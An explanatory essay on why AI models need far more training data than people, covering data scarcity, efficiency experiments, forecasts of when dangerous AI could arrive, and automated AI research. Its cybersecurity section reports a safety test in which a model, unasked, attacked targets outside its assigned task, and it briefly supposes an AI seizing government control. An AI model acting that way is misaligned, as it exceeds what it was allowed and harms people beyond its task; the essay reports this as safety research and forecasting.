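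Whether these programs are as sample-efficient as people depends on whether imagined practice counts as data. Byrnes thinks it should. DeepMind's AlphaZero played some 40 million games against itself to master chess. Byrnes says that if researchers showed it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million. In his view, people can't practise like that, because imagination replaces their experience instead of adding to it. Someone replaying yesterday's conversation, for example, isn't taking in much else.

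One possible answer is that the brain unconsciously simulates events much faster than they happen, though Byrnes finds this implausible. There is some evidence for a modest version. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus replay routes it has run, up to about twenty times faster than it ran them. If a person's brain did this through eight hours of sleep, it would get through 160 hours of experience a night, ten times as much as in a waking day. Even this generous estimate is far too small to close the gap with AlphaStar, which practiced more than ten thousand times as much as a human player.

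EfficientZero V2 already learns many simple games from about as much real play as a person needs. Only that real play matters to a company that is short of real examples. Judging whether machines learn as people do also requires counting the model's imagined practice, and most of the gap between machines and people remains when it is included.

Language models can already practise without new data when a program can check the answer, because running code is easier than predicting its result. World models would help most with skills for which real attempts are slow or expensive, such as negotiating a contract. Nobody has yet built a world model general enough for the range of work that language models do. In the narrower domain of driving, Waymo and Tesla both train their software inside learned simulators, so a lack of simulated practice can't explain why their cars need so much more driving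 than a teenager does.

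## Is training text running out, and would that close the gap quickly?

Developers have tolerated models that learn inefficiently because they could always collect more text. Many researchers expect the supply of new text to run out within a few years. Some people argue that the shortage will be enough to fix sample efficiency, because companies have had little reason to work on it so far and will soon have to.

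But companies may find it easier to work around a shortage of text than to build a learner that needs less of it. And a strong motive doesn't guarantee that they would close a gap as large as a hundred-thousandfold.

### How much text is left

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI. They first predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). Developers then learned to make better use of their text, partly by training on it more than once. In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

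Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which they estimated to cover 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 500 trillion tokens, though the true number could be from 130 to 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, a developer can use only 10 to 40 percent of web text without making the model worse. They then multiplied the total by up to five because a developer can train on the same page more than once, so the 300 trillion tokens already include repeated training.

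On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 had about ten trillion tokens, and the trend was for them to grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the whole stock after

$$t = \frac{\ln(300/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 3.9\ \text{years}$$

which is 2028, the middle of the forecast. Llama 4 Scout, with its 40 trillion tokens in spring 2025, was ahead of that schedule. Starting from there, the stock lasts until the second half of 2027 at the same growth rate. It lasts only until late 2026 at the 3.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for language datasets. Nobody outside the companies knows how close they are, since most of them no longer publish the size of their corpora.

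In December 2024, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that the world had reached "peak data", and compared text to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, along with Elon Musk's claim that developers have exhausted all human data. OpenMined develops software for learning from private data, so it has an interest in the matter, but the estimates partly support its argument. Villalobos and colleagues put the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, at 3,100 trillion tokens. They estimate that images are worth another 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. The shortage is of good public text that a company can simply download.

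### Computing power grows faster

The supply of web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, while the computation developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16 percent more text. Compute-optimal training needs twice as much text for every fourfold increase in computation, so they would need 32 times as much text.

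In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI also expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times as much computation as the largest models at the time of publication. If those earlier models were trained on 40 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal corpus in 2030 would be about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the effective stock. Epoch AI concedes that the data may be hard to find but thinks synthetic and multimodal data should make up the difference.

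The growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training computation slowed to that pace, the need for text would grow 1.6-fold a year, still far faster than the supply.

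A shortage may also do less harm than these rates suggest. With the corrected constants of the Chinchilla formula, training on 300 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion lowers the loss by only about 0.01. Small improvements in loss can still matter, since they may reflect the rare facts and unusual problems that separate a good model from a very good one. But a company that can't get the extra text gives up much less than it would have five years ago.

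### Ways around a shortage

The cheapest response is to use the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes and then loses value. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives a simple form of their rule. If a corpus has $U$ different tokens and each pass is worth a fraction $\delta$ less than the one before, then $E$ passes are worth

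$$D' = U\cdot\frac{1-(1-\delta)^{E}}{\delta}$$

tokens of new text. However many passes a developer makes, the total can't exceed $U/\delta$. Villalobos and colleagues took from the 2023 experiments that this limit lies somewhere between 3 and 15 times the original text. At the upper end, four passes are worth 3.6 times the text, ten are worth 7.5 times and forty are worth 14 times. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the text allowed them to scale by a further factor of two.

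Some models learn more than others from repeated text. A diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens, which differ on each pass, so the same text gives it a new problem each time, as it did for GPT-BERT. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found that diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful.

A company can also have a model write more text. Adding this text to the original corpus can help, even though the model learned only from that corpus. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a new document related to an existing one, then added its output to the original corpus. This worked better than repeating the corpus and brought a significant part of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text. Replacing the original text with model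 output can damage later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare events disappeared first, and after several generations the models wrote nonsense.

One likely reason is that a model needs many mentions of a fact before it can recall it reliably. If a corpus states a fact only twice, having a model rewrite those two passages in fifty ways supplies the missing mentions, but it can't add a fact the corpus never stated.

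Buying text is practical only in small amounts. If people write 1,000 words an hour for 20 dollars, ten trillion tokens would take 7.7 billion hours and cost over 150 billion dollars. Fortune reported that Epoch AI's researchers doubted it would be economical to pay millions of people to write. The experts' solutions and marking schemes that Patel describes cost far more per word, but a company needs far fewer words because each set is for one skill. Reinforcement learning then gets more training out of each set, most easily in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

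These methods get more training out of the existing text or use money and computation to produce more of it, and none requires a model to learn as a person does. A company that runs short of text will probably try all of them before it risks a training run on an unproven learning method, so the shortage gives companies less reason to develop human-like learning than one might expect from the growth rates.

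### Fixed text and free computation

Kim and colleagues studied what a developer could do with limited text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, a little less than an adult has heard and read by Patel's estimate. They first tried the usual approach of making more passes over the text and using larger models. Too many passes made the loss on new text rise again, contrary to the repetition formula, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models were fitting the quirks of the small corpus.

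A model with 1.4 billion parameters has ample room to store 200 million tokens, so limited capacity can't force it to generalise. Kim and colleagues used much stronger weight decay instead. In each training step, weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,u$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $u$ is the ordinary adjustment that reduces the loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. A parameter that helps with only one passage shrinks at every step until the model sees that passage again, while training keeps restoring a parameter that captures a common pattern. Developers usually set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which removes 0.01 percent of a parameter per step at the learning rate used for the largest model. Kim and colleagues found that the larger models needed a $\lambda$ of about 3.2, which removes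 0.32 percent per step at that rate. With that setting, larger models again reliably outperformed smaller ones.

They then trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of documents, and averaged their predictions. The models in such a group, called an ensemble, learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of the mistakes. With enough computation, an ensemble of two models with 300 million parameters each beat a single model with 600 million.

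| Method, 200 million tokens | Loss at the estimated limit | Data saved at that limit | Most data saved by a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 3.75 (best model trained) | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The often quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched what the usual approach would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

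Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even when the generated text came from a single model, a new model of the same size trained with it did better than the first, which is further evidence that synthetic text need not cause collapse.

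Kim and colleagues also tested how efficiently an already trained model learns mathematics. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of it comes from better settings. The run on 73 billion tokens used the dataset's original recipe, and processing fewer tokens per update was enough to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

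### The Slowrun challenge

Q Labs, a research company, turned the same problem into an open challenge called Slowrun. Entrants may use 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The organisers calculate data efficiency by looking up how much text a reference model from nanochat, a small open-source project, would need to reach the same loss. The first results were 2.4 times as efficient as the reference. Within a few weeks, by 19 March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total was ten times as efficient.

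In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 12.9. Training every model from scratch wastes computation, so the method takes many models from each run. The learning rate starts high, which moves the parameters to a new region, and then falls, which lets them settle. After every two passes through the text, the program saves a copy of the model and raises the learning rate again. Weight decay follows the opposite cycle and is strongest just before each copy is saved.

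Each new copy also learns from the one before it, which they call chain distillation:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,T^{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is essentially the ordinary loss. The KL term measures how far the new copy's probabilities are from the old copy's, after a number $T$ evens out both sets slightly. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.45, so the old copy has almost as much influence as the text. The text shows only that the next word was "sofa", but the old copy's probabilities also show that "couch" would have been nearly as good and "volcano" would not, so the new copy has more to learn from each token.

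Finally, Mandal and colleagues combine the copies' predictions as a weighted average, $p = \sum_i w_i p_i$, and choose the weights on a small sample of text that no copy has trained on. Some copies that do badly on their own get a large weight because they are right where the others are wrong.

The next table applies the challenge's conversion method to several results in their paper. The single-model figures are calculated here from the reported loss.

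| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Text the reference model would need | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1 pass | 3.802 | 230 million tokens | 2.3 |
| One model, 4 passes | 3.365 | 400 million tokens | 4.0 |
| Ensemble of eight models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | 1.0 billion tokens | 10.0 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | 1.2 billion tokens | 12.0 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | 1.3 billion tokens | 12.9 |

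One well-tuned model that makes four passes over the text accounts for a factor of four out of the headline 12.9. The reference model is a weak baseline at this size, with a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens. Raising the factor from 4 to 12.9 took 240 times as many passes. In the largest run, the models processed 96 billion tokens of repeated text to match a reference model given 1.3 billion, so the method saves text by using far more computation.

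Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold saving when they measure performance by three question-answering tests instead of loss. That estimate is less reliable, because the reference model improves so slowly with more text that a 14-fold saving and an 18-fold saving differ by less than one percentage point in test score. That difference is about the same as the uncertainty in each score.

Q Labs hoped to reach a 100-fold saving in data by the end of 2026. June's result of 12.9 was about an eighth of that, and getting there from 12.0 had taken nearly four times as many passes through the data. Entrants may have done better since, but the reference results published with the June paper stop at 2 billion tokens, so they can't measure a saving above 20-fold. A 100-fold saving would make 100 million tokens as useful as 10 billion, roughly the amount of text OpenAI collected for GPT-2 in 2019.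 The resulting model would still clearly fall short of a twelve-year-old's abilities.

### Practising on patterns first

Weight decay and ensembles help a network that starts with random parameters. Training the network on something other than language first might also give it a better start, as evolution may have done for people. Lee, Han and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), using moving patterns produced by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Their grid has 12 rows and 12 columns, each cell is in one of ten states, and a small network with random parameters determines a cell's next state from the cells around it.

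Lee and colleagues generated a new rule for each sequence and kept only those whose patterns a file-compression program couldn't shrink by more than half, which removed grids that quickly froze or repeated. They turned each block of four cells into a token and trained a model to predict the tokens. Since every sequence follows a different rule, the model can predict well only by inferring the rule from the earlier grids, so it gets practice at in-context learning without any words.

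After 164 million such tokens, the models went on to ordinary training on web text, mathematics or code. They typically reached a perplexity 4 to 6 percent lower than models without this first stage. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.) Models without it needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. A first stage of ordinary text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which control how much each earlier token affects the prediction of the next one.

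By October, however, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, had found a more mundane explanation for part of this. They repeated the experiment with the original settings and got a 5.4 percent improvement. When they then made the random starting values in the model's table of tokens much smaller, both kinds of model improved, but the one without the patterns improved more and caught up.

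They also compared the methods at equal computation, and training on patterns never beat training on real text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the models had to repeat them. The models largely forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they began training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting, but didn't make the models significantly better at language.

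The idea still holds in a limited form. When Stern and colleagues added the patterns on top of normal training, which took extra compute, the patterns still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting values. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. This fits a useful prior, which should matter most when a learner has little data. Children have far less data than frontier models, so the result is better evidence that people inherit good priors than that the method would be valuable to companies.

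### The distance that remains

If a 12.9-fold saving carried over in full to a frontier model, it would shrink a 100,000-fold gap to about 7,800-fold, which is still nearly four orders of magnitude. Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving would leave a gap of about 19,000-fold, and even a hundredfold saving would leave 1,000-fold. These savings can't be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. Both groups use ensembles and models that are very large for their data, so their results already include some of the sevenfold saving that the Chinchilla formula allows from increasing model size.

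Kim and colleagues' fitted curves show how far there is to go in terms of loss. They describe the loss from $D$ tokens as

$$L(D) = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

where $E$ is about 1.9 for every method they tried and $\alpha$ is about 0.235. Better methods mainly lower $A$. If a new method divides $A$ by some factor $r$, it needs $r^{1/\alpha}$ times less text for the same loss. The 5.17-fold saving corresponds to dividing $A$ by about 1.5. Closing a gap of 100,000 would require dividing it by 15, which would take seven successive improvements, each as large as the whole of theirs.

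That calculation holds only if savings measured on a few hundred million tokens persist at trillions. Kim and colleagues tested corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that they will, but Lee's result faded between 100 million and a billion tokens, so the savings may not last. Frontier developers also start from better methods than those used for the reference models in these experiments and may already use some of the improvements, so their remaining gain could be much smaller than thirteenfold.

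More fundamentally, these experiments compare models only with other models. An ensemble that matches a reference model trained on 1.3 billion tokens is still a poor language model, whereas a person who has encountered 100 million words can follow an argument and learn a new game. But if a frontier model's greater breadth accounts for a factor of 100 in the gap, the gap for equal competence is 1,000, and a thirteenfold reduction in the data needed would leave a factor of about 80. We can't determine from loss on web text which comparison is right.

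Published rates of algorithmic progress can make the gap look easier to close than it is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. If the need for data fell that fast, a 100,000-fold gap would close in about eleven years. But the estimate is for computation, and some of the progress came from using more data. Hoffmann and colleagues got a better model for the same computation by making it smaller and training it on more text, which improved compute efficiency but reduced sample efficiency.

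### Companies betting on a breakthrough

Several new companies hope to do far better than these experiments. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two of them. One, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million from investors including GV and Sequoia to build systems that learn more like people do. Its founders claim that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, which agrees with the word counts for adults and toddlers. They are considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters.

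Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Tworek wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reports no experimental results from either company. If Core Automation achieved the 100-fold reduction, that would be much better than anything described above, but most of the gap would remain.

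The investments support part of the argument from scarcity, since money is now going into a problem that few companies used to work on. But Tworek says he left OpenAI because this kind of fundamental research was no longer a priority there. If he is right, OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of data, had not yet changed direction in response to a possible shortage.

### Gradual progress or a sudden jump?

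Progress so far has been gradual and has come from many modest improvements. For instance, chain distillation raises the data efficiency of the 256-pass version of q0 from 10.8 to 12.0. Kim and colleagues' methods all have nearly the same $\alpha$, so each saves a roughly constant factor however much text there is. Patel suggests that people are on a different scaling curve. If that curve has a larger $\alpha$, people's advantage would keep growing as the amount of text increased, and combining constant-factor savings would not have the same effect.

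Such a method could appear suddenly. The brain proves that a physical system can learn from this little data, and it may depend on a principle that nobody has thought of. Early tests of new ideas also take little computation. By a rough calculation, even the largest q0 run used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers should be able to identify a method with a steeper curve through a series of small experiments, and a company could then scale it up in its existing data centres. New methods can also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason by reinforcement learning in late 2024, and within about a year all the leading developers were using the approach.

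AI systems might also find the method. The research organisation Forethought argues that AI's current need for large amounts of data doesn't have to delay automation, because AI that is superhuman at AI research could first invent a highly sample-efficient algorithm. AI using that algorithm would need only as many examples of each job as a person does, and companies could collect those in a few months. The argument assumes that AI can become that good at research while it still learns inefficiently. This may be possible, since machine learning experiments produce their own data and a computer can score them. The argument also assumes that the algorithm exists and that such research would find it quickly.

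Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that the whole sequence is unlikely to take less than a year. The cellular automata work supports some caution, because a promising result from March looked much weaker by October, after other researchers had changed the starting values and extended the training. A real breakthrough would have to pass the same kind of checks at several sizes, and the final checks would require expensive training runs.

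Over the next few years, the amount of text needed to train models is more likely to keep falling gradually than to drop suddenly. Researchers have several methods that work, and companies have a growing surplus of computation for running them. A sudden drop is possible, but it would require a new idea, and a shortage of text gives researchers more reason to look for one without making them much more likely to find it.

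## What does the gap imply about when dangerous AI could arrive?

If human-like learning requires a new idea, we can't predict when it will arrive from the growth of data centres. It could take a long time or come with little warning. Bouchard infers from the gap that general intelligence is far off, while Byrnes infers that somebody may reach it suddenly and on cheap hardware. When the LessWrong post called these conclusions nearly opposite, Byrnes replied that they sounded compatible. His reply is reasonable, because a method could take decades to find and then need very little development. Bouchard and Byrnes disagree more about what would follow the discovery and how dangerous it would be.

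Neither conclusion follows from the gap alone, and the premises that each writer adds are more doubtful than the gap itself.

### Why the wait might be long

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Bouchard takes general intelligence to mean learning quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly acquired skills doesn't count. The main example is AlphaStar, which beat professional StarCraft II players in short matches but didn't learn between games. Some leading players suspected that its results levelled off because the top league is small enough for the same people to meet it repeatedly and work out how to beat it. Bouchard would expect such a program to win a best-of-five match in one sitting but lose a best-of-100 match played over a month.

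Bouchard's estimate also assumes that nobody will find a much better method by 2032. A companion post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that researchers must solve first: planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If these were independent and each had a 32 percent chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all six would be about one in a thousand. Bouchard doesn't derive the figure this way, but the calculation shows how a list of obstacles can make success look very unlikely. The problems are probably not independent, because a learner that generalised as well as a person would need less data and would probably be more reliable.

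The companion post also says nobody can guess whether general intelligence is 30 or 120 years away, because nobody understands the science involved. This lack of understanding is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it also makes near-certainty about the next seven years harder to defend.

Some of Bouchard's evidence is also out of date. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any academic field. Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems are strong counterevidence, at least in mathematics. They weaken the companion post's claim that AI can't invent general intelligence because people would first have to build an AI that can invent things. A commenter on that post had already objected that OpenAI's o3 matched people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a rule from a few examples. Bouchard replied that the result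 was less exciting because AI systems may have had a tiny ability to generalise for years.

### Why the warning might be short

Byrnes points out that a single brain design, which evolved for life on the savannah and grows from a small genome, has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method nobody has found. In 2025, he guessed that a human-level AI using this method could run at human speed on something like one consumer graphics card, and could even be trained on one.

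He has estimated that such systems are roughly 5 to 25 years away. His forecast is more unusual for how little warning it predicts than for its date. He expects that once the new method clearly looks promising, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that thinks much better and faster than people in nearly every field. That work might take two years, or almost no time.

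Byrnes's reason is that a language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which quickly makes it useful but gives it no obvious way to go much further. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. He thinks the hard part is getting such a learner to do useful intellectual work at all. After that, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies.

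One objection is that developers would use these advantages earlier, to make up for the system's weaknesses, so its progress would look gradual. Byrnes answers that some obstacle would then have to hold back an already impressive system for years, and he can't think of one. But new technologies often run into unforeseen obstacles, so his not being able to think of one is weak support for a figure as low as 30 person-years.

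Byrnes's forecast of cheap hardware depends on the new method saving computation as well as data. He bases this expectation mostly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and he said in his reply to the LessWrong post that sample efficiency is not his main reason. Explaining away the efficiency gap would therefore leave most of his case intact.

The brain's size makes Byrnes's estimate look optimistic. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses would need 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes. He must be assuming that an artificial version can do without most of that storage. That assumption isn't absurd, since a child who took in information at the rate of speech would have received only a third of a gigabyte by age twelve. But nobody has shown that such a small network can learn as a person does.

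### Familiar parts and larger computers

Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong post, expects neither a long delay nor human-level AI trained on a gaming graphics card. He thinks that unfair comparisons and small networks account for most of the apparent gap, and that developers could close much of the rest with methods they already partly understand, such as world models, repeated practice on old experience, synthetic data and continual learning. Most of these methods use extra computation to get more out of each example.

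The Slowrun results support his claim about computation, since the later reductions in training text took far more of it. But experiments with known methods can't show how much computation an undiscovered one would need, which is the kind Byrnes has in mind.

Knoche's other premise, that the known parts will be enough, has less support. Nobody has combined them in a general system, and the measured savings are far smaller than the gap in word counts. He admits that some ideas are missing, mainly about how to learn a world model that keeps improving with use. He and Byrnes both expect learning with a world model to be important, so they disagree mainly about how much new science it requires and how much it will cost to run.

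### When inefficient training pays

Patel's case for automating office work despite the gap rests on spreading the cost of training over many uses. Suppose it costs $C$ to teach a model a skill, each use then costs $r$, and a person would charge $w$ for the same work. Automation pays once the number of uses $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{C}{w-r}$$

If teaching the skill costs 50 million dollars and each use saves 5 dollars, the company needs 10 million uses to break even. Accountants might perform a common task that often in a few days, but technicians will never make that many repairs to a type of machine with only 200 owners. If a better learner cut the cost of teaching a hundredfold, 100,000 uses would be enough. On these assumptions, better sample efficiency extends automation to rarer tasks, but companies can begin automating common ones without it.

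This argument assumes that much valuable work consists of common tasks a model can practise in advance. In robotics, that can be far from true. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to train robots for complex, open-ended work.

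Bouchard gives other examples of scarce data. Therapists can't publish their sessions for privacy reasons, negotiators make deals in private, and hardly anyone has filmed the use of some obscure factory tools. Data also go out of date when the work changes. Scarcity should protect a job best when few people do it, nobody records how, and it takes a long time to tell whether they did it well. It protects a job less when a company has records but keeps them private, because an AI developer can offer to buy them.

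In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He argued that training models on tasks with checkable answers would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. AI companies' spending on this training is some evidence that they don't expect such a learner immediately, but they could also be doing it to earn money from current models while they wait.

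### Danger without efficiency

Even if a model learns inefficiently, it has to learn to break into computers only once, because it can then be copied any number of times. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its risk scale. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

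The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of a pre-release version of Astra. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed it in 6.3 percent of runs.

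OpenAI made the Critical judgement about its own model, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it. Even so, Astra reached this level without learning from as little data as a person does. The results are strong evidence that at least one dangerous capability can arrive while the efficiency gap remains wide.

Hacking suits an inefficient learner especially well. Public code is abundant, a program can check whether a break-in worked, and developers can build as many practice networks as they can afford. Scarce data may offer more protection against other dangers. Biologists pass on some laboratory skills in person, and it can take weeks to find out that an experiment has failed. An AI trying to take control of a government would have few chances to rehearse, and its opponents would adapt, as AlphaStar's did. But a model can advise a person who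 already has the missing skills. Any protection from scarce data would also weaken if somebody found a much more efficient way for models to learn.

### Could inefficient systems find an efficient method?

AI companies hope to automate their own research and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Those researchers wouldn't need to learn like people, because inventors don't need the abilities they build into their machines. The programmers who wrote the best chess programs, for example, could never have played at that level. This answers a reader's objection in the comments on the Dwarkesh site that the plan is circular, because systems that can't learn like people would have to discover how people learn.

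Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how the plan could work. It starts from "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. At parity, the systems would probably still learn less efficiently than people, but would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge.

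The main reason to take the plan seriously is how many automated researchers there could be. Tom Davidson of Forethought, in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive the field's biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of automated ones. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, they could make AI dramatically more capable through better software, without waiting for new chips. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* argues that automated research could still matter if language models turned out to be a dead end, because the automated researchers could explore other approaches.

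Some people in and around the industry expect this soon. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He has inside knowledge and a financial interest, though he says he reached this view reluctantly. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as automation spreads.

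Bouchard and Byrnes doubt that language models can do this. Bouchard argues that research changes too often for a system that needs a lot of data to adapt. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, more like search engines or programming libraries than like scientists.

Forethought calls a related difficulty the paradigm tax. Today's models understand current AI methods because they learned from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When an AI system invents a new method, no such material exists, and a model that needs many examples won't learn the method from a few write-ups. The system would have to write a large and varied set of training material itself. Better data will also be harder to get. Developers can now hire experts who know more than their models, but once the models surpass the experts, the models will have to produce the better examples themselves.

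Whether these difficulties would stop progress or only slow it depends on how they enter the feedback loop. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ the total research done so far. A simple model of the loop is

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = c\,S$$

In the first equation, research improves the software, and in the second, better software does more research on the same hardware. Each doubling of $S$ then takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is 1.2, because each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and slows down if $r$ is 0.6, because each takes 59 percent more.

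Lowering $c$ makes every doubling take longer by the same proportion, so an accelerating loop still accelerates. Forethought argues that the paradigm tax and the shortage of superhuman data would work in roughly this way, and would be unlikely to more than double the time the process takes. This is an assumption. If each new method differed more than the last from anything people had written about, each might also be harder to learn, which would have the same effect as a lower $r$.

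The need for computation could lower $r$ directly. Automated researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, but each experiment still needs chips. Forethought notes that some improvements work better in larger training runs. If progress would be half as fast without growth in the size of training runs, the estimate of $r$ would halve, which would turn the accelerating example above into the slowing one.

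### What an efficient learner could do with all the text

A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains as many words as about 150,000 adults combined have taken in. If a system trained on that much text learned as much from each new page as a person does, it could have a specialist's knowledge of a very large number of fields and connect them in ways no single reader could. A reply on the Dwarkesh site, apparently by Patel, calls the prospect of learners like this, with the speed and coordination of digital minds, "far scarier and wilder" than today's models.

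It could also learn jobs from far fewer examples. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in one occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience, much more than any person needs to learn a job. Once one copy had learned the job, a company could run as many copies as its computers allowed.

An AI that had read everything still wouldn't know what nobody has written down, such as the results of an unfinished drug trial. Much of the text also repeats what other pages say. The AI's advantage over a well-read person would therefore be smaller than the ratio of 150,000 suggests.

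Forethought replies to a different doubt, that a method discovered on computer tasks might fail in the physical world. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The human brain can learn string theory, even though it evolved long before anyone studied it. These are good reasons to expect a general learning method to transfer. But AlphaZero could play millions of games, each with a clear result. A diplomat gets few attempts and may never learn which decision made the difference, so a learner with an excellent method could still have too little to practise on.

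Businesses might also refuse to share their data, since it may be what distinguishes them from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to pay well for the data or promise not to use it for anyone else. It guesses that most work in competitive industries would be automated within a year of the software explosion. A year seems short, because thousands of firms, their employees and their regulators would also have to adjust.

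### Warning time and rules based on computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A consumer graphics card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would do about $6\times10^{22}$ in 20 years, less than 1 percent of the threshold. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, a brain-like AI could therefore complete the equivalent of a human upbringing without coming near the threshold. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such systems once the method is known, so he thinks monitoring giant data centres would help only marginally.

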